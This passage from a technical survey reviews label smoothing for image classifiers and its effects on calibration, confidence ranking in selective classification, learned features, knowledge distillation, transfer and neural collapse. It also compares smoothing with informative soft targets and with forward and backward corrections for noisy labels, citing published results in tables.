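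Other researchers also vary the amount of smoothing. Park and colleagues apply it only when the gap between logits exceeds a set margin, and increase it as the network's confidence grows. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their method had an ECE of 1.1%, against 3.2% for standard smoothing. *FedLAS* (2026) criticises both standard and margin-based smoothing for addressing only overconfidence. It adjusts the smoothing according to the size of the network's internal feature vector and adds a check for both overconfidence and underconfidence. All these methods set the smoothing from the network's own losses, outputs or features, so they can reduce confidence more selectively but do not use outside evidence of which labels are wrong.

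### Calibration and refinement

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models answer the same 20 questions and each gets 16 right.

- Model A gives 99% confidence to its 16 right answers and 90% to its four wrong ones. Its ECE is 18.8%.
- Model B gives 90% confidence to ten answers, of which nine are right, and 70% to the other ten, of which seven are right. Its ECE is zero.

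Model B is better calibrated than model A, but its confidence is worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A user who wants only correct answers can get 16 from model A by setting a confidence threshold of 95%, but no threshold works for model B, because even its most confident answers include a mistake.

Singh and colleagues use the term "refinement" for this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. In a perfectly refined model, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong answer. They measure refinement by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 50% for random confidences, 100% for model A and 66% for model B.

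The team compared hard targets with label smoothing, the confidence penalty, focal loss and Mixup on several image datasets. These are some of the results for smoothing:

| Test data and network | ECE, hard targets | ECE, smoothed | AUROC, hard targets | AUROC, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.8% | 3.9% | 90.9% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 93.8% | 73.5% |
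| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 8.5% | 8.2% | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 87.0% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 5.9% | 86.8% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet-v2, ResNet-50 | 8.1% | 3.6% | 85.0% | 83.7% |

Smoothing lowered AUROC in every row, whether or not ECE improved. The drop was very large on CIFAR-10 and under two points on ImageNet and the bird photographs. Singh and colleagues suspect that over-fitting explains this difference, since their hard-target networks classified 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly.

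The other methods of limiting confidence mostly reduced refinement less than label smoothing did. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 88.3% with the confidence penalty and about 84% with focal loss or Mixup. However, the confidence penalty also improved calibration less than label smoothing did in this case.

A single summary score can improve even when the ranking of answers by confidence gets worse. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, reflects both calibration and refinement. With smoothing, the same VGG-16's Brier score improved from 10.9 to 10.5, while its AUROC fell by 15 points.

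Singh and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, and its first part is sound. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Lowering all confidences then lowers ECE until the overconfidence is gone, regardless of which answers are right. They also argue that better refinement lowers ECE, but they replace the model's accuracy with a formula for the accuracy, averaged over thresholds, of a rule that sorts answers into right and wrong. For a model with 94% accuracy and an AUROC of 90%, the formula gives 55%.

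### Selective classification

Ranking matters most when a system may decline to answer. In selective classification, the system accepts a prediction if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold and otherwise rejects it, for instance by passing a medical scan to a doctor. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

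In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested how smoothing affects this trade-off. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S-16, on ImageNet, and a third network to label each pixel of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They changed only α within each set of runs and left out Mixup and CutMix, which would also have altered the labels.

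When the ImageNet models had to classify every image, smoothing slightly reduced their errors. As coverage fell, the smoothed models soon became worse than those trained on hard targets, and more smoothing widened the gap. With risk limited to 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed model had close to zero coverage because even its most confident predictions contained too many mistakes, as with model B above. In one street scene, both the smoothed and the hard-target network mistook part of a pavement for road, but the smoothed one ranked this mistake among its more certain predictions.

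The team also mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the models had not trained on. They then accepted only the most confident 10% of predictions, 9,088 in all. The table gives the number of errors among them, adding together the counts for photographs and sketches:

| Smoothing rate α | ResNet-50, all errors | ResNet-50, errors on sketches | ViT-S-16, all errors | ViT-S-16, errors on sketches |
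|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 74 | 125 (1.4%) | 35 |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 296 | 260 (2.9%) | 102 |
| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 549 | 357 (3.9%) | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 647 | 548 (6.0%) | 294 |

With label smoothing at the usual rate of 0.1, the ResNet-50 made nearly three times as many confident errors as with hard targets, even though its error rate over the whole mixed set was lower. Most of the extra confident errors were on sketches.

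The effect was in the same direction in smaller tests on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two sets of customer records. It was weaker on the customer records, where the models made few errors and the estimates were noisy. The tests on reviews and customer records used α = 0.6, which is far higher than usual.

The harm that Xia and colleagues found may not extend to training sets with many wrong labels. Han and colleagues report the area under the risk-coverage curve, for which lower is better. Smoothing raised this area from 2.8% to 3.4% on Food101 but lowered it from 13.6% to 12.2% on the CIFAR-100 images with random wrong labels.

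Many published image models are trained with label smoothing, though their papers don't always mention it. Xia and colleagues found it in the public training code for EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt. They suggest that smoothing helps explain why earlier surveys found that the confidence scores of some highly accurate models were surprisingly poor at separating wrong answers from correct ones. Smoothing could also contribute to the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues measured in ConvNeXt.

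### Why the ranking gets worse

In theory, smoothing should not change the ranking of answers by confidence. The best prediction under smoothing, (1 − α)η + α/K, still rises with the true probability η, so a network that fitted its targets perfectly would rank its answers as well as it would without smoothing. Xia and colleagues therefore look for the cause of the worse ranking in imperfect fit.

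They subtract the gradient of the hard-target loss from that of the smoothed loss, which leaves the extra force that smoothing applies to each logit. For the highest logit, the one that decides the prediction, this is

α(1 − P_error) − α/K

where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. A positive value pushes the logit down. The term −α/K is the same for every logit, so it has no effect on the probabilities, and the push that matters is α(1 − P_error).

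Suppose a network is 90% confident in its predictions on two images, but the prediction has a 95% chance of being right on the first and 40% on the second. At α = 0.1, the downward pushes from smoothing are 0.095 and 0.040. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence more for the prediction that is more likely to be right, and the less reliable one moves up in the ranking. The difference is larger with a single hard label, because the push is α if the prediction matches the label and zero if it doesn't.

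The trained networks show signs of this. When a ResNet-50 was trained with smoothing, its wrong predictions had higher top logits than right predictions with the same top probability. With hard targets, the top logits of the two groups were roughly alike. These measurements support the explanation but don't prove it, because they were made on new images and the derivation concerns training.

The imbalance probably doesn't fully explain the loss of ranking. Singh and colleagues found the worst loss on CIFAR-10, where their hard-target networks made almost no mistakes on the training images. If the smoothed networks fitted the training set equally well, the imbalance had hardly any wrong predictions to act on late in training. The researchers' own explanation may matter more there. They argue that pulling all confidences towards the same value brings those of right and wrong answers closer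 together.

Zhou and colleagues' MaxSup avoids the imbalance during training because it always penalises the highest logit. Their ResNet-50 reached 77.7% accuracy on ImageNet with MaxSup, compared with 76.9% with label smoothing. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MaxSup had an ECE of 14.5%, compared with 15.8% for label smoothing.

### Repairing the ranking after training

Temperature scaling can't restore a lost ranking in a two-class model, because dividing every logit gap by the same constant keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence. Xia and colleagues instead recommend logit normalisation, an existing method that replaces the top probability with the score

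max_k (z_k − z̄) / (Σ_k |z_k − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

Here z̄ is the average logit, and p is a whole number from 1 to 8 chosen on held-out images. The predicted class stays the same, and only the order in which the system rejects predictions changes.

The method works because a smoothed network's top logit contains information that its top probability leaves out. Suppose the two largest centred logits are 6 and 3 for one image and 9 and 6 for another, and ignore the rest. The top probability is 95% for both images because it depends only on the difference between the two logits. With p = 2, however, the normalised scores are 0.89 and 0.83, so the image with the larger top logit ranks lower. In a smoothed network, the prediction for that image is more likely to be wrong.

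Normalisation greatly improved the rankings of the smoothed models and brought the rankings of ViT-S-16 and the street-scene network close to those of their hard-target versions. On ImageNet, a developer could therefore keep the small accuracy gain from smoothing and still reject mistakes effectively. Normalisation made little difference to models trained on hard targets, whose top logits held no such extra information.

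Normalisation does not fully correct the ranking. In one street scene, a large misclassified area still ranked high in confidence afterwards. The new score is also not a probability, so a system that must report the probability that its answer is correct still needs separate calibration.

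## Effects on learned features, and soft targets that carry information

Label smoothing also changes what a network computes before it produces any logits. The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, the feature vector x, and the output layer compares x with one weight vector w_k for each class. Müller and colleagues treat w_k as a template for class k. Leaving out bias terms, the logit is the dot product x·w_k, and

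‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x·w_k + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually about the same, so a larger logit means a shorter distance to the template. A gap of g between two logits corresponds to a difference of 2g between the squared distances.

Because the optimal logit gap is the same for every wrong class, each training image should lie equally far from all the wrong templates and closer to its own by a fixed amount. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the optimal gap is 4.51, so the squared distance to each wrong template should be about 9 larger than the squared distance to the right one. All images of a class have the same target, so they gather in a tight cluster.

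Hard targets leave a network free to divide probability among the wrong classes in any way. For example, if a network with three classes (poodle, another dog breed and fish) gives "poodle" a probability of 90% for a picture of a poodle, the hard-target loss is 0.105 however it divides the other 10%. With smoothing at α = 0.1, the loss is 0.30 if the two wrong classes get 5% each, and 0.41 if the other breed gets 9.9% and the fish 0.1%. Smoothing therefore penalises the network for giving the other breed a higher probability than the fish, even though a poodle looks more like another dog.

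### What the projections show

To make this visible, Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time, found the plane through their three templates and projected the feature vectors of individual images onto it. For airplanes, automobiles and birds from CIFAR-10, hard targets gave broad clusters. Smoothing gave much tighter clusters at the corners of a regular triangle, although the two networks were about equally accurate. On CIFAR-100, one cluster that was very tight on the training images spread towards the centre on new images, which is consistent with the network's varied confidence on those images.

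The most informative case was an ImageNet network with two similar classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, and a dissimilar one, tench (a fish). With hard targets, the two poodle clusters lay close together and positions varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so one could measure how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc at a constant distance from the tench template, and this information almost disappeared.

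Müller and colleagues also estimated the loss of information directly. Using 600 training images, half airplanes and half dogs, they estimated the mutual information between the input image and the difference between the two logits, a measure of how well that difference identifies the image. It could range from zero to log 600, or 6.4 nats. It rose quickly early in training and then slowly fell, especially with smoothing. Late in training it was slightly above log 2, or 0.69 nats, the value for a network whose logits depend only on the class.

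Label smoothing does not erase all the information in a network's outputs, particularly about similarities between whole classes. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, averaged a smoothed network's outputs over 1,300 training pictures of standard poodles. On average, the network still gave miniature and toy poodles more probability than unrelated classes. Similarities between classes can survive in such an average even if the outputs no longer show how one standard poodle differs from another.

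### Distillation from a smoothed teacher

These differences matter in distillation, which trains a student network on a teacher's output probabilities. The usual loss combines the label with the teacher's output:

(1 − β) H(q, p) + β H(p_teacher(T), p(T))

Here β is the weight on the teacher, and both networks' logits are divided by a temperature T. The division is meant to help the student learn from the teacher's small probabilities, which is a different purpose from that of temperature scaling. Chandrasegaran and colleagues repeat an example from the original work on distillation, in which a teacher gives a handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. The ratio shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but both probabilities are too small to affect the student's loss. At T = 3 they become about 1% and 0.1%.

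Müller and colleagues noticed a problem when they distilled a network with 1,200 units per layer into one with 800 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

| Training of the teacher | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets, with dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing (α = 0.1), without dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

The student trained with the better teacher performed worse. The comparison can't show how much of the difference smoothing caused, because smoothing replaced dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training.

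A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, varied the smoothing rate more systematically. Smoothing rates up to 0.6 improved the teacher, a ResNet-56. Students that learned from teachers trained on hard targets, at temperatures from 1 to 16, all beat students trained directly with label smoothing. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than the directly smoothed students, and sometimes did worse. The smoothed teachers' outputs seemed to give students little information beyond a softened label.

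### The dispute over compatibility

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. They accepted that smoothing erases information, but argued that most of the lost information concerns classes that are easy to tell apart, such as poodles and tench. In their own projections, smoothing moved the clusters of two similar poodle classes further apart, which should make similar classes easier for a student to distinguish.

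Their students learned from the teacher's outputs alone, at T = 1. With a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet, training the teacher with label smoothing raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 71.4% to 71.8% and a ResNet-50 student's from 76.3% to 77.1%. The gains were larger on bird species, from 77.1% to 78.4% and from 80.9% to 82.4%. But the bird teacher trained with smoothing was 1.6 points more accurate, so the students may have gained from a better teacher despite the lost information.

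Chandrasegaran and colleagues traced the disagreement to temperature. They trained students at several temperatures, with these accuracies:

| Data and student | T | Hard-target teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| | 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| | 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| | 2 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| | 3 | 75.4% | 75.8% |
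| Bird species, MobileNet-V2 | 1 | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| | 2 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| | 3 | 81.3% | 79.0% |

At T = 1 the smoothed teacher was always at least slightly better, but at higher temperatures it was usually worse, by up to three points. They attribute this to "systematic diffusion". A higher temperature, they argue, raises the probabilities of similar classes relative to the correct one, so the student's features drift towards those classes, undoing the separation that Shen and colleagues had described. Measurements of the distances between class centres support this explanation.

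Dilution may also contribute. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, a teacher that fits its smoothed targets exactly gives the label 90% at T = 1 but only 2% at T = 3. The other 98% is spread evenly over the wrong classes and carries no information about the image. A student that could copy the teacher's logits perfectly would reach the same result at any temperature, so dilution should hurt small students most. The ResNet-50 student did lose less than the ResNet-18.

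Temperature explains the MNIST result well, because the student there matched the teacher's logits by squared error, which Müller and colleagues describe as equivalent to a high temperature. It explains their CIFAR-10 result less well, because the smoothed teachers were already at T = 1. But that experiment let the hard-target teacher use higher temperatures, which affects the comparison. When each teacher in the table uses its best temperature, the smoothed one does better by 0.1 points for the ResNet-18 and 0.5 for the ResNet-50, and worse by 0.2 for the MobileNet.

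A smoothed teacher can work well at T = 1, so the claim that smoothing ruins a teacher is too strong. But a developer who uses one loses most of the benefit of raising the temperature.

### Transfer to new tasks

Developers often reuse a trained network's features for a different task, and this too depends on information that the original classes did not require. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. Label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%. The team then either froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on its features, or fine-tuned the whole network. These are the accuracies on seven of the new tasks:

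| New task | Frozen, hard targets | Frozen, smoothed | Fine-tuned, hard targets | Fine-tuned, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 74.6% | 72.7% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 75.2% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Birds | 55.4% | 53.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Scenes | 62.0% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 63.6% |
| Cars | 60.3% | 54.8% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Pets | 92.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

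With frozen features, smoothing lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on car models and by less on most other tasks. Pets were the exception, which fits the explanation because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that tightly clustered features are over-fitted to the original classes, rather than to the original images.

To measure the clustering, they used

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

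where d_within is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and d_total the average over all images. R² is 1 when each class shrinks to a single direction. It was 0.35 with hard targets and 0.42 with smoothing. Across the losses, greater separation went with worse transfer (a rank correlation of −0.93). Smoothing was one of the milder cases. Squared error reached an R² of 0.85, and its frozen features gave only 15.3% on cars.

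Fine-tuning removed almost all of the cost. The losses had changed mainly the last few layers, which change a good deal in fine-tuning anyway.

Zhou and colleagues report a larger drop in accuracy with frozen features on CIFAR-10, from 81.4% with hard targets to 74.6% with smoothing. Their hard-target figure is 11 points below Kornblith and colleagues' on the same data, so the test procedures must differ, which makes the drops hard to compare. Features from Zhou and colleagues' own method, MaxSup, reached 81.0%. MaxSup also kept more of the spread within each class than smoothing did, with an average distance of 0.29, against 0.26 for smoothing and 0.31 for hard targets. Smoothing did not lower the score when they fine-tuned ImageNet networks to label the pixels of scenes. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 42.1% after hard targets, 42.4% after smoothing and 42.8% after MaxSup.

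### Neural collapse

Tight, evenly spaced clusters also appear without smoothing if training goes on long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets well past the point where they classified nearly every training image correctly. They named the resulting pattern neural collapse. It has four parts:

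1. The feature vectors of each class converge to the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so three classes form a regular triangle.
3. The weight vectors of the output layer line up with the class averages.
4. The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class average.

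Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, compared hard targets with smoothing at α = 0.05 over 800 passes through the training data. The networks trained with smoothing collapsed sooner and more completely. When the clusters were equally tight, the smoothed networks' class averages were also more evenly spaced, again because smoothing favours equal logits for all the wrong classes.

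They also analysed a simplified model in which training can move each feature vector freely. Near the optimum, the curvature of the smoothed loss varies less across directions, so gradient descent converges faster. This helps explain the speed of the collapse, but features in a real network cannot move freely.

Collapse is less clearly good for a network. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial changes improved as collapse progressed. Guo, Ross and colleagues attribute smoothing's accuracy gains to the even spacing and suspect that excessive tightness is a form of overfitting. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data accompanied worse test and transfer performance.

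Kornblith and colleagues separated the two effects in one experiment by varying the temperature of a loss, which controls how tightly the classes cluster. As the clusters tightened, raising R² from 0.56 to 0.77, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, while accuracy on cars with frozen features fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Beyond some point, tighter clusters made the features less useful for other tasks without improving accuracy on the original one.

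K class averages can all be the same distance from one another only if the feature space has at least K − 1 dimensions. Müller and colleagues point out that this equal spacing is impossible for a translation model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and 512 feature dimensions.

### Teacher outputs as soft targets

Label smoothing lowers a network's confidence and treats all wrong classes alike. Other soft targets also lower confidence, but their probabilities on the wrong classes contain information. If a network improves when trained on these targets, the gain may come from the lower confidence or from the information, so it is more useful to compare them with label smoothing than with hard targets.

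In distillation, the information in the soft targets comes from a teacher trained on the same kind of data, and it can differ from one image to the next. Some researchers have argued that distillation works mainly as a form of label smoothing. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two methods improved accuracy by similar amounts with the full training sets, but only distillation made good use of smaller portions of the data. A study that used only the full datasets could therefore have missed what the teacher contributes.

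The teacher's probabilities also need to be well calibrated. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that a more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student, and reports that reducing the teacher's calibration error improved distillation. A teacher can also pass on its mistakes, which Müller and colleagues raise as a concern for translation, where a model predicts only about 80% of the next tokens correctly even on its training data.

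### Similarity between classes

Dividing a fixed smoothing rate α unevenly among the wrong classes takes less compute. In *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, Liu and JaJa (2020) give the labelled class a target of 1 − α and each wrong class a share of α proportional to exp(−βd), where d is its distance from the labelled class. The division is uniform at β = 0, and a larger β favours similar classes, so a picture of a dolphin has a higher target for "seal" than for "rose". They computed the distances from raw pixels, from the features of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), or from word vectors of the class names, which place words with similar meanings close together.

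They measured calibration, with α = 0.1 throughout. These are some of the ECE values:

| Data and network | Hard targets | Temperature scaling | Uniform smoothing | Pixels | Autoencoder | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 12.2% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 25.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

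Uniform smoothing already achieves most of the improvement over hard targets, so most of the benefit comes simply from lowering confidence. Word vectors improved on uniform smoothing in every case, but pixel distances did worse than uniform smoothing for the ResNet-18, so dividing the probability unevenly helps only if the similarities are right. Part of the method's advantage may also come from having an additional setting to tune, β.

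Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, let the network learn the division during training. The label always keeps 90%. For each class, a row of a matrix C holds the shares of the other 10%, which start out equal. Simply minimising the usual loss over both the network and C would fail, because the cheapest solution puts each row's entire share on one wrong class. They therefore use two losses:

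- H(target, prediction) updates only the network.
- H(prediction, target) updates only C, so that each row moves towards the network's average output for that class.

The learned rows resemble human judgements of similarity. On CIFAR-10, for example, the row for "dog" gives a large share to "cat". The class clusters remain tight, as with ordinary smoothing, but the distances between them are again unequal, so tight clusters do not require equal spacing.

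On CIFAR-100, Label Smoothing++ reached 79.3% accuracy with a ResNet-18, compared with 77.3% for ordinary smoothing and 75.9% for hard targets. However, the figures for the older methods came from earlier papers. When Chhabra and colleagues ran all the methods themselves on image data, its gains over ordinary smoothing were smaller, between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

Their distillation tests show how much of a teacher's information concerns classes and how much concerns individual images. A student can learn from the matrix C alone, which gives all images of a class the same target. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student reached 79.8% with the matrix and 79.9% with the full outputs of the teacher from which C came, so class similarities were nearly sufficient. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small ShuffleNet student reached 64.8% with the matrix and 67.0% with the full outputs of a ResNet-101, so information about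 individual images helped more. In the same tests, teachers trained with ordinary label smoothing beat teachers trained on hard targets in six of seven pairings, which again contradicts the claim that label smoothing and distillation are generally incompatible.

### Mixup and human votes

Mixup gets its soft targets from the way it constructs new inputs. It blends two training images x_i and x_j, and their hard targets q_i and q_j, in the same random proportion λ:

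x = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

q = λq_i + (1 − λ)q_j

An image blended from 70% cat and 30% truck has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck". This target describes the image correctly if both original labels are right, but it carries no information about whether cats resemble trucks. Blending also doesn't correct a wrong label.

In Chhabra and colleagues' tests, mixup raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.3% to 66.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Adding Label Smoothing++ raised it to 81.5% and 66.4%. Because mixup changes the images as well as the labels, its gains can't be credited to the soft targets alone. Whether mixup calibrated better than uniform smoothing varied by network. Liu and JaJa measured an ECE of 4.6% with mixup and 2.4% with uniform smoothing for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, but 2.3% and 2.8% for a WideResNet.

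Human votes are the most direct evidence that an image is ambiguous. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues released CIFAR-10H, which contains about 50 people's judgements of each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 30 of 50 people call a blurred picture a cat and 20 call it a dog, the target is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, while a clear picture has a target close to 1 for a single class. Networks trained on these distributions generalised better to other image collections and were more robust to adversarial changes than networks trained on hard labels.

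Votes are imperfect too, since a 60% share of 50 votes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and people who all misread an image in the same way produce a confident wrong target. But votes come from outside the network and vary with the image, so they can reveal a doubtful label, whereas uniform smoothing softens every label by the same amount. Soft labels for pairs of answers apply the same idea to preferences.

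## Label smoothing when some labels are wrong

Most datasets have only one label per example, so a developer can't see which labels are wrong but may be able to estimate how many are. Methods for noisy labels therefore start from a model of how mistakes arise. In the simplest model, each label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and otherwise changes to one of the other K − 1 classes at random, regardless of the input. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also gives the version that Szegedy and colleagues used to describe label smoothing, where the replacement can be the original class. With ten classes, replacing 20% of the labels this way makes only 18% of all labels wrong. Some work on reward models assumes this version with α = 0.1.

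Suppose there are two classes, a fifth of the labels are flipped (ε = 0.2), and pictures of a certain kind show a cat 95% of the time. The label is then "cat" for 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of them, so the best prediction under hard targets is 77%. Smoothing clean labels at α = 0.4 would also lower the best prediction from 95% to 77%.

"Cat" is still the more common label, though. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, point out that uniform noise leaves the best choice of class unchanged, so a flexible network with enough data should classify correctly without any correction. With limited data, it may memorise individual wrong labels instead. Wrong labels can therefore do harm by lowering the best prediction's confidence and by giving the network false examples to memorise. Smoothing lowers confidence further, but it may reduce the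 memorising.

Uneven noise can also change which label is most likely. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog" but no dogs are labelled "cat", then in a group of similar pictures where 75% show cats, only 45% have the label "cat". A network that fits these labels will answer "dog". Smoothing can't correct this, because it moves 45% towards 50% but never past it. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, shows that giving the two labels different weights can correct it. Here, errors on "cat" labels should get a weight of 0.7 and errors on "dog" labels a weight of 0.3.

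### Forward and backward correction

A noise matrix T describes all these cases. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. A developer who knows T can use it in two ways.

Forward correction passes the network's prediction through the noise before comparing it with the label. With two classes and a flip rate of ε, the loss is

−log((1 − ε) p_y + ε (1 − p_y))

For the cat pictures, this loss is lowest on average when the prediction is 95%, because the noisy version of the prediction is then 77%. Label smoothing at α = 0.1 would instead give a prediction of 74%.

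Backward correction leaves the prediction alone and changes the loss. Let ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 be the ordinary losses for the labels 1 and 2. The aim is to find new losses, L_1 and L_2, whose average over the noise equals the clean loss:

(1 − ε) L_1 + ε L_2 = ℓ_1

ε L_1 + (1 − ε) L_2 = ℓ_2

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates L_2. Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is

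L_1 = ((1 − ε) ℓ_1 − ε ℓ_2) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the given label has a weight of 1.33 and the other label a weight of −0.33. Label smoothing gives the other label a positive weight, so it changes the loss in the opposite direction from this correction. Natarajan and colleagues derived the two-class formula, including a version for unequal flip rates, and robust DPO applies it to preferences. Patrini and colleagues extended it to any number of classes by multiplying the vector of losses by the inverse of T.

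The contrast is clearest in terms of the margin m, the logit of the given label minus that of the other. With ordinary loss log(1 + e^(−m)), smoothing and backward correction each add one linear term:

smoothing: log(1 + e^(−m)) + εm

backward correction: log(1 + e^(−m)) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

These are the losses on a single example at ε = 0.2:

| Margin m | Hard target | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
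|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 5.35 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.24 | −1.32 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.00 | 0.22 | −3.33 |

Forward correction keeps the loss between 0.22 and 1.61. The curve is nearly flat at large negative margins, so a label that contradicts a very confident prediction has almost no effect on training. The backward loss has no lower limit, so a network can keep reducing it by raising its margins on the labels it has memorised. The backward loss's weights also grow with the noise, reaching 3 and −2 at ε = 0.4, which makes the average over a small dataset much less reliable even though it is correct in expectation.

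Patrini and colleagues proved that both corrections have the same optimum as ordinary training on clean labels. Backward correction has the stronger guarantee because its expected loss equals the clean loss for every prediction.

### Known and estimated noise

Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections on images with artificial label noise. In some tests the noise was uniform. In others, labels moved to one particular similar class, for instance from "truck" to "automobile". These are the test accuracies for a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 44-layer one on CIFAR-100, from single runs:

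| Data and noise | Hard targets | Forward, known T | Forward, estimated T | Backward, known T | Backward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 86.6% | 87.7% | 87.9% | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% to a similar class | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% | 74.3% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 57.9% | 64.0% | 58.6% | 55.1% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% to a similar class | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% | 36.8% | 18.5% |

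In the last row, most examples of each class are mislabeled as one particular other class. Forward correction with the true matrix still reached 68.4%, almost equal to the 68.5% the same network reached when trained on clean labels. No method that only limits confidence could do this, because the most common label in each class is wrong.

Backward correction did much worse despite its stronger guarantee. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting the matrix caused numerical problems, or that the loss is harder to optimise.

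Much of the benefit disappeared when they had to estimate T. Their method first trains a network on the noisy labels. For each class, it finds the image the network most confidently assigns to that class, assumes it is a perfect example, and uses the network's probabilities for that image as the class's noise rates. This requires a perfect example of every class and a network that predicts noisy labels accurately. CIFAR-100 has few images per class, and in the hardest test the estimate made forward correction slightly worse than no correction.

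### Why smoothing helps anyway

In theory, then, smoothing is the wrong response to noise. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, tested whether it is wrong in practice. They added 20% uniform noise to the training labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and measured accuracy on clean test images. The CIFAR figures below are averages of five runs with α = 0.1 for every method, which is about half the value that matches the noise:

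| Data and network | Hard targets | Smoothing | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |

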